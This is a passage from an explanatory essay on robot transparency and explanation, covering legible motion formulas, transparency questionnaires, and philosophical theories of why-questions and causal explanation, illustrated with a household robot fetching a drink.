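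At least one of the scored questions was about why the robot did something, and the diagram didn't state any reasons. Viewers presumably saw which drive was active when the robot stopped and inferred the reason from that. This supports Wulff and colleagues' claim that people can infer the why from the what and how, at least for a robot with six drives. The pantry robot would be harder, because a user who saw "get drink: pantry" highlighted on a screen could confirm where the robot was going but couldn't infer the brother's breakfast.

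The share of online viewers who said they understood the robot's objective hardly changed, from 68% without the diagram to 74% with it. A supplier who had only asked people whether they understood the robot would have concluded that the diagram had almost no effect.

Someone in another room can't see a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers instead had a robot speak its choice of behaviour aloud, and in initial experiments this improved people's understanding about as much as the display did. A robot that muttered "roaming" all day would probably annoy a household, but one that said "going to the pantry" once might save someone from having to ask where it was going.

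### Movements that give away a goal

A robot can also be transparent through its movement, without a screen or a voice. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion, which people tend to confuse. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The handwriting in a diary, for example, may look the way the writer's friends would expect and still be hard to read.

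Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics in full. They assume that an observer expects an efficient robot. If $C[\xi]$ is the cost of a path $\xi$, such as its length, then cheaper paths are more predictable:

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

For legibility, the observer reasons in the other direction, from the path so far to the goal. Suppose the robot started at $S$ and has reached $Q$. Write $V_G(Q)$ for the cost of the best route from $Q$ to a goal $G$, and $P(G)$ for how likely the observer thought that goal was beforehand. The observer's belief is then

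$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\, P(G)$$

The fraction compares going to $G$ by way of the observed path with going there directly. If the observed path would be a roundabout way to reach the fridge, the fridge becomes less likely to be the goal.

Suppose the pantry and the fridge are each 5 units from the robot, and the observer initially considers them equally likely. The robot takes a direct path of 1 unit, which leaves 4 to either. The fraction is $\exp(-1-4)/\exp(-5) = 1$ for both goals, so the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. Now suppose the robot instead takes a bent path of 1.2 units, which leaves 4 to the pantry and 5 to the fridge:

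$$P(\text{pantry}) = \frac{\exp(-0.2)}{\exp(-0.2) + \exp(-1.2)} \approx 0.73$$

The distance already travelled counts equally against both goals, so it cancels out. The observer's guess changes because the fridge is now one unit further away than the pantry. The whole trip is now 5.2 units long instead of 5, which lowers the predictability score by about 18%. The observer now has a good idea of where the robot is going, but still doesn't know why it is going there.

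The legibility of the whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$, with a weight $f(t)$ that counts early moments more:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

For example, an evaluator might check the observer's belief at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the observer gives the pantry probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the direct path and 0.73, 0.9 and 1 on the bent one, the scores are 0.58 and 0.83. Both robots end up at the pantry, but the observer becomes confident of that goal sooner with the bent path.

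The calculation depends heavily on what the observer initially believed. A user who is 90% sure that the robot will go to the fridge, because there was a can in it last night, would give the pantry a probability of only 0.23 after seeing the same bent path. The movement is least informative to this user, who is also the most likely to ask for an explanation.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas with 432 people online, who watched a dot, a robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. Those judging legibility stopped the video as soon as they knew the target. They scored higher for speed and accuracy on the paths that the formula rated as more legible, 6.75 against 5.73, though the effect was small. The predictability formula worked for the dot and the human but failed for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what path they expected HERB to take, each imagined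 a different one. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. People don't share one idea of an efficient path when they don't know what the robot's body can do.

A visitor who meets a home robot in the hallway mainly wants to know which side it will pass on, so its destination may also be the wrong thing to reveal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway while a robot came towards them. When the robot's movement signalled its passing side, people walked more smoothly, rated it as more competent and found the encounter less demanding than when it signalled its destination. In a study of distraction with another 45 people, legible motion still helped participants walk smoothly when they were distracted, but their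 ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

Goyal and colleagues represent distraction by dividing the costs in the observer's calculation by $\lambda$, which is larger for less attentive observers. With $\lambda = 2$, the 0.73 in the pantry example falls to 0.62. As $\lambda$ grows, this value approaches 0.5, at which point the observer learns nothing from the bent path.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to robots that help a person pursue their own goal. The robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred, and how much control it takes shows how confident it is in that inference. This comes closer to explanation, since the inference is often part of the reason for what the robot does. If the robot had misheard "fizzy drink" as "biscuits", such a signal could reveal the mistake before the robot reached the pantry.

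### Scoring transparency

In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) developed TOROS, a questionnaire for measuring how transparent a robot is. They started from four assumed dimensions of transparency: explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding", which is how well a person can form a picture of how the robot works. They wrote 64 statements, 16 for each dimension, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

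Next, 322 people saw pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station, in versions with high or low explainability, legibility and predictability. The researchers looked at which answers rose and fell together, and removed statements that were redundant or fitted no group well. This left 26 statements in three groups, not the planned four:

- Illegibility has ten statements, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me."
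- Explainability has seven, such as "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions."
- Predictability has nine, such as "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions."

People's answers did not cleanly separate the three properties. Changing how well the robot explained itself affected the predictability score more than changing its predictability did (effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.07), and the illegibility score more than changing its legibility did (0.13 and 0.03). A supplier could therefore raise a robot's predictability score by improving its explanations, without changing how it behaves.

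A further 901 people watched videos of a robot called Pepper and answered the questionnaire in English, German or Italian. Their scores differed very clearly between the more and less transparent versions. The three-group structure fitted the English and Italian answers acceptably but the German ones less well, and people answering in different languages seemed to use some statements differently. A pass mark set using English answers therefore shouldn't be applied in a German care home without checking it first.

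TOROS measures how transparent a robot seems, so a user who believed a false story about the brother could honestly agree that the robot's explanations were clear and useful. The opposite error is also possible. In the online experiment with R5, the diagram greatly improved viewers' knowledge but barely changed how many of them thought they understood. TOROS would be a reasonable way to compare how people experience two designs, but a buyer should also test what people learn, as Wortham and colleagues did.

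Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, used a task instead of ratings alone. In an online study, they showed people of various nationalities videos of a robot moving or folding cloth, cut into clips, and asked them to put the clips in order. Correct ordering earned up to six points, and questions about the robot's intention, what people expected it to do and their confidence added up to two more. Each person saw one of five versions:

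| Captions | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| short, throughout | 7.19 |
| detailed, only when something unexpected happened | 6.73 |
| none | 6.63 |
| short, only when something unexpected happened | 5.95 |
| detailed, throughout | 5.75 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nair and colleagues recruited 85 people, but only 58 remained after attention checks, with as few as six in one group. They suggest that a short explanation is enough to improve transparency, but these results are too weak to establish this. The captions also barely count as explanations under the division into what, how and why. A short one read "Folding the cloth" and a detailed one "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". A caption that gave a reason, such as "Folding it again because it came open", might have scored quite differently.

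### When more information makes understanding worse

Nair and colleagues' detailed captions scored lowest, even lower than having no captions. With such small groups this could easily be chance, but the result is plausible because people reading a long caption aren't watching the robot.

The evidence is stronger for movement. A robot can keep raising its score on the legibility formula by bending its path further. Dragan and Srinivasa compared seven degrees of exaggeration with 297 people and found that legibility rose at first and then levelled off. They suspected that the most exaggerated path was confusing people halfway through, so they showed another 90 people only the first half of a path. People were less confident about the goal with the most exaggerated path than with a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. In the formula, the observer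 chooses only between the fridge and the pantry, but if the robot swings far enough to the side, another explanation becomes more plausible, for instance that it is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient, and hence how surprising, a legible path may become. With three objects in a row, exaggeration doesn't help when the robot is heading for the middle one, because leaning either way points to a neighbour.

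Information can also improve one belief and distort another. In the online experiment with R5, 36% of viewers without the diagram thought the robot was "thinking", compared with 65% of those with it. The two groups rated its intelligence about the same, and the science centre visitors showed no such effect. Whether this counts as a misunderstanding depends on what viewers meant by "thinking", but a robot that picks the highest-priority item from a list of six isn't thinking the way most people do. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn about overtrust as well as information overload. Wortham and Theodorou's *Robot transparency, trust and utility* finds a complex relationship between the three, particularly outside industry.

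R5's planner reports the status of every element of its plan as it runs. To limit how much information viewers saw, Wortham and colleagues hid the lower branches of the plan diagram, leaving mostly the six drives visible. An engineer looking for a fault would want to see the hidden branches. It would make sense for the pantry robot to show the household one line about its destination and provide the rest on request.

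### Sorting five behaviours

Each of the following behaviours belongs mainly under transparency, interpretability or explainability.

| Behaviour | In the kitchen | Main place |
|---|---|---|
| status light | blue means "going to the pantry" | transparency |
| log file | records the 0.1 chance of a drink and the time of each movement | transparency |
| legible arm movement | the arm curves away from a jar to show that it wants the bottle | transparency |
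| readable rule | "try the fridge first if the chance of a drink is above 0.4" | interpretability |
| spoken "because" | "because your brother drank the can this morning" | explainability |

The log file and the readable rule are the easiest to confuse, since both are text that someone can open. A log of a neural network's billions of internal numbers would make the robot transparent but not interpretable, because everything would be visible and nobody could follow it. If the supplier kept the pantry rule in a locked file, the robot would be interpretable but not transparent. A log can also contain what an explanation needs, but somebody still has to find the line about the brother and recognise that it answers the question.

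Some of these placements would change under the rival definitions. Under Wallkötter and colleagues' definition, the light and the arm movement could count as explainability, because both are cues that let an observer infer something about how the robot is behaving. Under the draft IEEE standard, the spoken answer would count as transparency as well as explainability if it was honest.

A sentence containing "because" doesn't always give a reason. "I'm going to the pantry because I'm getting your drink there" is phrased as an explanation, but the user could have learned as much from the blue light. "Because your brother drank the can" gives a reason, but if the can is still in the fridge, the reason is false and the user would have been better off with only the light.

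## Working out which why-question is being asked

A true answer to a why-question may not address what the user wants to know. "Because your brother drank the can" explains why the robot chose the pantry over the fridge. But if the user was saving the pantry bottle for guests and wants to know why the robot didn't ask first, this answer doesn't help. On one influential account in the philosophy of science, a why-question includes the alternative the questioner has in mind, called the contrast.

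### Deriving the trip from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, wrote that science tries to answer "why?" and not only "what?". They treated an explanation as an argument. Its premises, the explanans, state general laws and particular conditions, and its conclusion, the explanandum, describes what happened. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, which must be testable and true and must include a law that the argument needs.

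One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass does. The laws of heat conduction and expansion, together with the facts about this thermometer, imply both the drop and the rise.

The trip to the pantry fits this pattern if a rule in the robot's software can stand in for a law of nature. The rule is that the robot takes the route with the shortest average time. The conditions are the two travel times and the 0.1 chance of a drink in the fridge. The rule and the conditions together imply that the robot will go to the pantry.

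Hempel and Oppenheim added that a fully adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known it in time. This test is demanding but useful for robots, because an inspector with the rule and the three numbers could have predicted the trip before the user asked for a drink. They also warned that it is easy to invent a motive for an action afterwards, and accepted a motive as an explanation only if someone could test whether it was present and if general laws connected it to the action.

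The best-known objection to the model concerns a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. One can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. But one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out, this second derivation also meets the model's conditions, yet the shadow doesn't seem to explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

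Similarly, the kitchen robot tries the fridge first if it estimates the chance of finding a drink there at above 0.4, so if it goes to the pantry first, its estimate must have been 0.4 or lower. An inspector could work out the robot's belief this way. But if the user asked why the robot expected no drink in the fridge, "because I'm going to the pantry" would not explain the belief.

An argument can also fail to explain its conclusion because it relies on irrelevant facts. In an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. It follows that Jones won't get pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. A robot's log could supply many arguments like this, for instance if the robot happened to go to the pantry every time its battery was more than half full.

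### Bromberger's exceptions

In 1966, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger proposed that the answer to a why-question names whatever made the case an exception to a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions illustrates this with the rule "no gas expands". The rule is false unless its exceptions are added, such as when a gas's temperature rises at constant pressure. If a sample of gas expanded for this reason, the correct answer is that it got hotter at constant pressure. The answer leaves out the fact that the sample is a gas, because that fact would equally have supported the conclusion that the sample did not expand.

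A similar rule for the robot might be that it never goes to the pantry for a cold drink unless the fridge is probably empty or something is blocking the fridge door. The robot would then answer "why are you going to the pantry?" by saying that the fridge is probably empty. The answer leaves out the user's request for a drink, which alone would have sent the robot to the fridge. People answer such questions in much the same way.

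Bromberger wanted his theory to exclude backward answers. Suppose a taut 50-foot wire runs from the top of an upright utility pole to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. The pole must be 40 feet tall, but the wire doesn't explain its height. Under Bromberger's theory, the wire isn't an answer because a pole can be 40 feet tall without one, so no law connects the two. Teller replied in 1974 that the theory still allows a very similar answer, that if someone stretched a 50-foot wire from the top of the pole, it would touch the ground 30 feet from the base. This is true of every upright 40-foot pole, so a law does connect it to the height, but it explains the height no better than the wire did.

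Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, thought that Bromberger had overlooked the unspoken "rather than" in why-questions and had to compensate with complicated conditions on the answers.

### A topic, a contrast and a kind of reason

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different questions in different contexts. Three things determine which question someone is asking:

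$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact the person asks about, such as the robot's trip to the pantry. The contrast class $X$ contains the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation $R$ determines what counts as a reason, such as an event that led up to the topic or a purpose it serves. For example, one answer to "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" is that the heart pumps it, and another is that it brings oxygen to the tissues.

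A statement $A$ is relevant if it bears the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrast class. "Because $A$" is a direct answer if $A$ is relevant, and it makes the following claim:

$$P_k \text{ is true, every other member of } X \text{ is false, and } A \text{ is true}$$

The word "because" adds nothing to this claim and only signals that $A$ is meant as the kind of reason the person wanted. If the user asks why the robot is going to the pantry rather than the fridge, and the robot answers "because your brother drank the can", it claims that it is going to the pantry, that it isn't going to the fridge and that the brother drank the can.

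The following three questions share a topic but need different answers.

| Question | Alternative | An answer that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Why the pantry rather than the fridge? | The robot goes to the fridge. | "Your brother drank the can this morning." |
| Why the pantry rather than asking me? | The robot stops and asks the user. | "Your request was clear, and nobody had told me the bottle was for guests." |
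| Why you rather than my brother? | The brother goes to the pantry. | "You asked me, and he has left for school." |

The missing can explains only what the question about the fridge asked. An empty fridge would have been a good reason for the robot to ask the user what to do. If anything, the brother having drunk the can is a reason to send him for another drink.

A question can also rest on a mistake. Van Fraassen says that a why-question arises only if the people talking accept that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and if what they accept doesn't rule out every possible answer. If the ice is in the freezer compartment of the fridge, the robot will go to both the pantry and the fridge, so "why the pantry rather than the fridge?" has no direct answer. The robot should correct the user by saying that it is going to the fridge too, for ice.

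Sometimes a why-question arises but has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ten people with untreated syphilis, of whom only John develops paresis, a later complication. If this happens by pure chance, there may be no answer to why John developed it rather than the other nine. But there is an answer to why he developed it rather than Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis. Some robots choose partly at random. If such a robot picked randomly between two identical bottles, it could explain why it took a bottle rather than a can, but any reason it gave for taking the left bottle rather than the right one would be made up.

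### Ranking the answers

Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by asking how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers. He immediately rules out any answer that contradicts accepted knowledge.

To judge how strongly an answer favours the pantry, the evaluator has to set aside the knowledge that the robot went there, since otherwise the probability of the pantry is already 1. Suppose someone who knows the household's habits, but nothing about this morning, would expect the robot to go to the pantry with a probability of 0.2 and to the fridge with a probability of 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

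| What the person then learns | Pantry | Fridge | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 for the fridge |
| The brother was at home this morning. | 0.30 | 0.70 | about 2 to 1 for the fridge |
| The brother drank the can. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 for the pantry |

The can is clearly the better answer. It makes the brother's presence redundant, because someone who knows that he drank the can learns nothing more about the robot's route from hearing that he was at home. Philosophers say that the can "screens off" the brother's presence. Van Fraassen's example is a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, even though each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. So if Janet applied to the history department and didn't get in, her choice of department is a better answer to why she was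 rejected than her sex is.

This criterion is harder to apply to robots. The pantry robot's choice depends only on its estimate of 0.1, so the estimate screens off the brother. A robot programmed to apply the criterion mechanically might answer "because I estimated a 10% chance", which is worse for most users than hearing about the brother. Van Fraassen recognises the problem. He compares only answers that give the requested kind of reason, and accepts that when one state leads to another in a fixed sequence, each earlier state may be an equally good answer. Which one the robot should mention then depends on what the listener already knows.

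Van Fraassen says he is less confident about this ranking than about the rest of his theory, and he offers no formula for combining the criteria. The theory therefore helps a buyer more in identifying the question than in scoring the answer.

### Citing a difference

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretable models) proposed a stricter test for contrastive answers, the Difference Condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires a causal answer to "why this rather than that?" to cite both a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the alternative that didn't happen.

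In the kitchen, one cause of the trip is that somebody put a bottle in the pantry. The corresponding event for the fridge would be somebody leaving a can in it, but none was left because the brother drank the only one. A complete answer is "there's a bottle in the pantry, but your brother drank the can in the fridge", but the robot doesn't have to mention the bottle if the user knows about it.

The condition excludes some answers that are true and sound reasonable. "Because you asked for a drink" names a cause of the trip, but the same request could also have led the robot to the fridge, so it doesn't explain why the robot went elsewhere. An evaluator can catch such answers by asking whether the robot could have given the same answer if it had done the other thing.

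Lipton also thought that a contrast makes sense only if the two possibilities have histories similar enough for a difference to stand out. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?" fails a related requirement.

Some philosophers think contrasts are an unnecessary complication. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argued that contrastive questions are equivalent to questions about a single proposition. On this view, "why did the robot go to the pantry rather than the fridge?" means "why did the robot go to the pantry and not to the fridge?"

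Mark Risjord replies with the example of Art, a vegan who is allergic to chocolate and eats fruit for dessert. If someone asks why he ate the fruit rather than skipping it and eating ice cream, the answer is that he is a vegan. If the alternative was skipping it and eating chocolate, the answer is his allergy. Eating the fruit rules out both alternatives, since each involves skipping it. "He ate the fruit and didn't choose the ice cream" is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as "he ate the fruit and didn't choose the chocolate", so Temple's view would make the two questions equivalent. Risjord's reply seems right, because a robot that treated them as the same question could not determine which answer to give.

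### Does anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen thought that context could even account for the flagpole. In his story, a servant says that a tower's owner chose its height so that its shadow would cover a particular terrace at every sunset. In this context, the shadow's length appears to explain the tower's height. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, replied that the owner's desire for a long shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height. Their reply is more convincing, since the desire, unlike the shadow, existed before the tower.

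Kitcher and Salmon also objected more generally that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation. If someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and takes the relevant kind of reason to be the influence of the stars, then a true description of the planets' positions on that day would count as an answer. With enough freedom to choose the relation, almost any true statement could explain any other. They argued that the only way to avoid this was to add limits that van Fraassen would not accept, because those limits would give theories an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe.

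Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, replied that van Fraassen had already limited which factors can be relevant. Accepted science determines the possible factors, and the context selects from among them. On this view, the question about Kennedy should be rejected because no accepted theory includes the influence of the stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply plausible but raises the concern that it relies mostly on current science to determine what is relevant. It therefore gives little guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

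A household robot also needs a limit on which facts count as relevant. Without one, it could answer "because it's Tuesday", which may be true and related in some way to the trip. The robot's decision model can set this limit, as accepted science does for Lloyd and Anderson. A fact is relevant only if it is in the model or affected something in it. The brother's drink is relevant because it lowered the estimate for the fridge. The day of the week is irrelevant unless the robot has learned, for example, that the brother usually takes the can on Tuesdays.

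This limit is definite enough to put in a contract when the robot has a readable model, because an inspector can look up what the model contained. If the robot instead uses a neural network whose contents can't be looked up, an engineer would have to find out by experiment, for example by replaying the request with and without the images of the brother.

### Requests that don't ask why

*Explanation* has a broader meaning in ordinary speech than in these theories. Dray, in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, challenged the common assumption that every explanation answers a why-question. The philosopher Charles Cross later adapted van Fraassen's scheme to cover how-questions, at least where "how" means "in what way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cross added a marker for whether the alternatives are true or false. They are true when someone asks how reptiles reproduce,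 in contrast to mammals and birds. All three groups reproduce, and the person wants to know how reptiles do it differently. A user who asks how the robot gets a cold drink from the pantry, as opposed to the fridge, is asking the same kind of question. Both places can supply a cold drink, but the one from the pantry needs ice.

Sakai and Nagai divide requests for explanation into what-, how- and why-questions. They consider why-questions the hardest and most important, but say that how- and why-questions start from "what?". People can often skip that step with each other because they have so much in common, but a robot's user often can't. For example, a user who thinks the robot is heading for the fridge won't ask why it is going to the pantry.

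Sakai and Nagai also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two kinds of "why?" question, "how come?" and "what for?". Of the two reasons they suggest for the trip to the pantry, the brother's drink answers "how come?" and having a cold drink for later answers "what for?". In van Fraassen's terms, these questions can have the same topic and contrast but different relevance relations. Sakai and Nagai think it is particularly important for robots to answer "what for?".

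Two answers that can both be true at once illustrate the distinction: "your brother drank the can" cites a cause, and "to get you a cold drink as quickly as possible" cites a goal. A user who already knows the robot's goal will learn nothing from the second answer. When a robot should cite causes and when it should cite goals is a separate question.

### What people want to ask a household robot

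In October 2025, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues at King's College London published *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, a large collection of questions that people would ask a household robot. They recruited 100 people online. Each watched four or five of 15 short videos of robots doing chores such as folding clothes or cooking, and read two of seven written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out.

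Participants wrote two questions about what they had just seen or read, and two more that they thought such a robot should be able to answer. They also rated each question's importance to them from 1 to 5. The researchers removed 144 of the 2,037 responses, most of them commands such as "Could you clean the fridge?", which left 1,893 questions. One researcher sorted these into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person independently sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them.

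| What people asked about | Share |
|---|---|
| details of what the robot did | 21.4% |
| what the robot is able to do | 12.6% |
| how well the task went | 10.7% |
| why the robot did something | 9.8% |
| the state of the home and the things in it | 8.1% |
| times and durations | 6.5% |
| how the robot knew something | 6.4% |
| the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% |
| possible problems and how it would handle them | 6.1% |
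| how the robot decided something | 5.4% |
| what it will do next | 4.3% |
| how it works technically | 2.7% |

(The counts behind these shares add up to 1,948, so some questions apparently went into more than one category.)

Fewer than one in ten of the questions were why-questions, even though the instructions for the first pair called for "questions in response to which the robot has to explain itself". The instructions for the second pair were broader, which probably lowered the share somewhat. Including the closely related questions about how the robot knew or decided something raises the share to only about 22%.

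Participants didn't consider why-questions especially important either. After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, Wachowiak and colleagues estimated an average importance of 3.58 for why-questions, the second lowest of the 12 categories. Questions about possible problems scored highest, at 4.01. The gap is moderate, and no category scored below 3.5.

These figures probably understate how often people would ask why at home. Many of the videos came from demonstrations by companies and researchers, and only a few of the written reports described failures. People have less reason to ask why when a robot folds a T-shirt as expected than when it unexpectedly walks past the fridge. Wachowiak and colleagues would like to add videos of robots making errors or breaking social norms. They also note that each participant saw a given robot do a given task only once, and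 that people might ask different questions after living with a robot for a while.

The format also affected what people asked about. Of the questions about the written reports, 36% concerned details of what the robot did, compared with 16% for the videos, where people could see the details for themselves. Participants with little experience of robots asked more about such details than experienced participants (23.3% against 15.7%).

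A care home that writes a robot's duty to explain into a contract would do better to list the kinds of question the robot must answer, and use the theory of why-questions only for why-questions. If the contract defined explanation as answering why-questions, the robot would have no duty to answer about nine in ten of the questions in this collection. A philosopher could still maintain that this definition is strictly correct. Hempel and Oppenheim would not have counted the answer to "What temperature did you cook the food at?" as an explanation, because the question is a request for a fact.

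### When the robot picks the wrong contrast

Only 28% of the why-questions in the collection stated an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" For the rest, the robot would have to work out the alternative itself. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that it could infer alternatives from its surroundings. If someone asks why it chose the orange, for example, it could compare the orange with the other fruit on the table. This would work for the fridge and the pantry. It would be less likely to work for the user who wanted the robot to ask first, because the robot's camera can't detect that option.

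Emphasis can help show which question is being asked. "Why are *you* going to the pantry?" suggests that the brother should have gone, while "why are you going to the *pantry*?" suggests going to the fridge instead. But the emphasis may be lost if the robot converts speech into plain text before interpreting it.

In conversation, the user's next remark often reveals the mistake. Suppose the user asks why the robot went to the pantry, and it answers that the brother drank the can. The user replies, "I know he did, but that bottle was for tonight." The user accepts the answer as true but is still dissatisfied, which suggests the robot answered a different question. Giving more evidence that the fridge was empty, such as by describing what its camera saw at breakfast, will only make things worse. The robot should change the contrast and say it didn't ask because nobody had told it the bottle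 was for guests.

Some apparent why-questions aren't requests for information. In van Fraassen's story about the tower, a guest who is enjoying the terrace exclaims, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" The host takes this literally and explains the history of the tower and the geometry of its shadow, though the guest only wanted to stay outside. Wachowiak and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a question about whether the robot was afraid that a plate would fall off the counter. The person may have wanted the robot's assessment or wanted it to move the plate.

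It is harder for the robot to notice that it has misread a question when the user says nothing. Someone who hears about the brother and walks away may be satisfied or may have given up. The robot can make a misreading easier to catch by including the contrast in its answer, for example by saying "I went to the pantry instead of the fridge because your brother drank the can." A user who meant something else can then correct the robot at once. This makes the answer longer, so it is probably worth doing only when the robot is unsure what the user meant.

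Before accepting a robot, a buyer can test whether it works out which why-question is being asked. The tester asks "why did you go to the pantry?" in three staged situations: the user expects a can in the fridge, the user was saving the bottle, or it was the brother's turn to fetch the drinks. If the robot mentions the missing can every time, it is not distinguishing between the three questions.

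## Choosing between causes and reasons as the answer

A robot that has understood the question "why the pantry rather than the fridge?" still has several true answers to choose from. "I estimated a 10% chance of a drink in the fridge" gives a cause, something that brought about the trip. "I thought the fridge was empty and wanted to save you time" gives reasons, the considerations someone acts on. "Your brother drank the can" can be read as either a cause or a reason.

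Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, illustrates the difference with someone who oversleeps and misses a lecture. Oversleeping is a reason why the person missed it, but not a reason for which they missed it, since they never considered it and decided to stay away. Sandis thinks there are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, found in its programming and surroundings. Whether it also acts for reasons is more controversial, and the answer affects what it may say about itself.

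### What counts as a causal explanation

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. This rules out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow, because the shadow did not help cause the height. But the causal history of the pantry trip is enormous, and includes the brother's drink, the user's request, the charged battery and the factory that built the robot. On Lewis's account, a fact about any of these is explanatory information, so a robot needs another way to choose which one to mention.

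James Woodward, another philosopher, tied explanation to intervention. Roughly, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome, provided the change does not affect the outcome by any other route. If the brother had not taken the can, the robot would have gone to the fridge, so his taking it helps explain why the robot went elsewhere.

Woodward's test also shows how the can mattered. If a visitor puts a new can in the fridge after breakfast and the robot doesn't notice, its estimate stays at 0.1 and it still goes to the pantry. If an engineer instead changed the estimate to 0.5, the robot would try the fridge first, even if it were empty, because the average time would fall to 45 seconds, compared with 50 for the pantry. Changing the estimate to 0.3 would not change the route, since the average would be 55. The contents of the fridge affected the route only through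 what the robot had recorded about them. We would call such a record a belief in a person, so a careful causal account of the trip is quite close to an account of the robot's reasons.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl added the listener to the definition. They represent what the listener knows as the set of situations that the listener still considers possible. In their 2005 definition, a fact explains an event to that listener if it meets four conditions:

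- The event happens in every situation the listener considers possible, so the listener already accepts that it happened.
- In each of those situations where the proposed fact holds, it is enough to cause the event.
- No smaller part of the fact would do the same job.
- The listener considers it possible that the fact holds and possible that it doesn't.

Suppose the robot goes to the pantry if it has seen the brother take the can or if something is blocking the fridge door. A user who watches it go can't tell whether one or both of these happened, or which one. "I saw your brother take the can" therefore meets the fourth condition and explains the trip. The brother already knows that he took the can, so "You took the can" fails the condition for him. But if he doesn't know that the robot was watching, "I saw you take it" would still be news to him.

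Halpern and Pearl also allow an explanation to include facts about how things work, for listeners who don't know them. Someone who doesn't know that the robot compares average times may need to hear that too. Halpern and Pearl's definition is the most useful of the three for a robot, but it assumes that the robot knows which situations the listener has in mind, and most household robots would have to guess.

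### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl also sorts causal questions into three levels, each requiring more knowledge than the one before. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) apply these levels to robots in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*. The kitchen questions below are illustrations.

| Level | In symbols | A question about the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | $P(y \mid x)$ | If the brother's school shoes are gone, how likely is a trip to the pantry? |
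| Doing | $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ | If someone hides his shoes, how likely is a trip to the pantry? |
| Imagining | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | He took the can and the robot went to the pantry. Where would it have gone if he hadn't? |

The $do$ marks something that a person or robot makes happen rather than observes. The $z$ stands for anything else they observe. In the last row, $x'$ and $y'$ are what actually happened, and $y_x$ is what would have happened under $x$.

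Suppose the brother drinks the can in view of the robot before school, five days a week, and never at weekends. His shoes are gone on exactly the days when the robot goes to the pantry, so the first probability is 1. If someone hid the shoes every day, the robot would still go to the pantry only on school days, so the second probability would be 5/7, or about 0.71. A robot that had learned only the pattern might say "because your brother's shoes are gone", which predicts the trip perfectly but doesn't explain it.

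The third level concerns one particular morning. If a chair was also blocking the fridge door that morning, the robot would have gone to the pantry whatever the brother did. The statement "If he'd left the can, I'd have gone to the fridge" would then be false for that morning, although it is true on most days.

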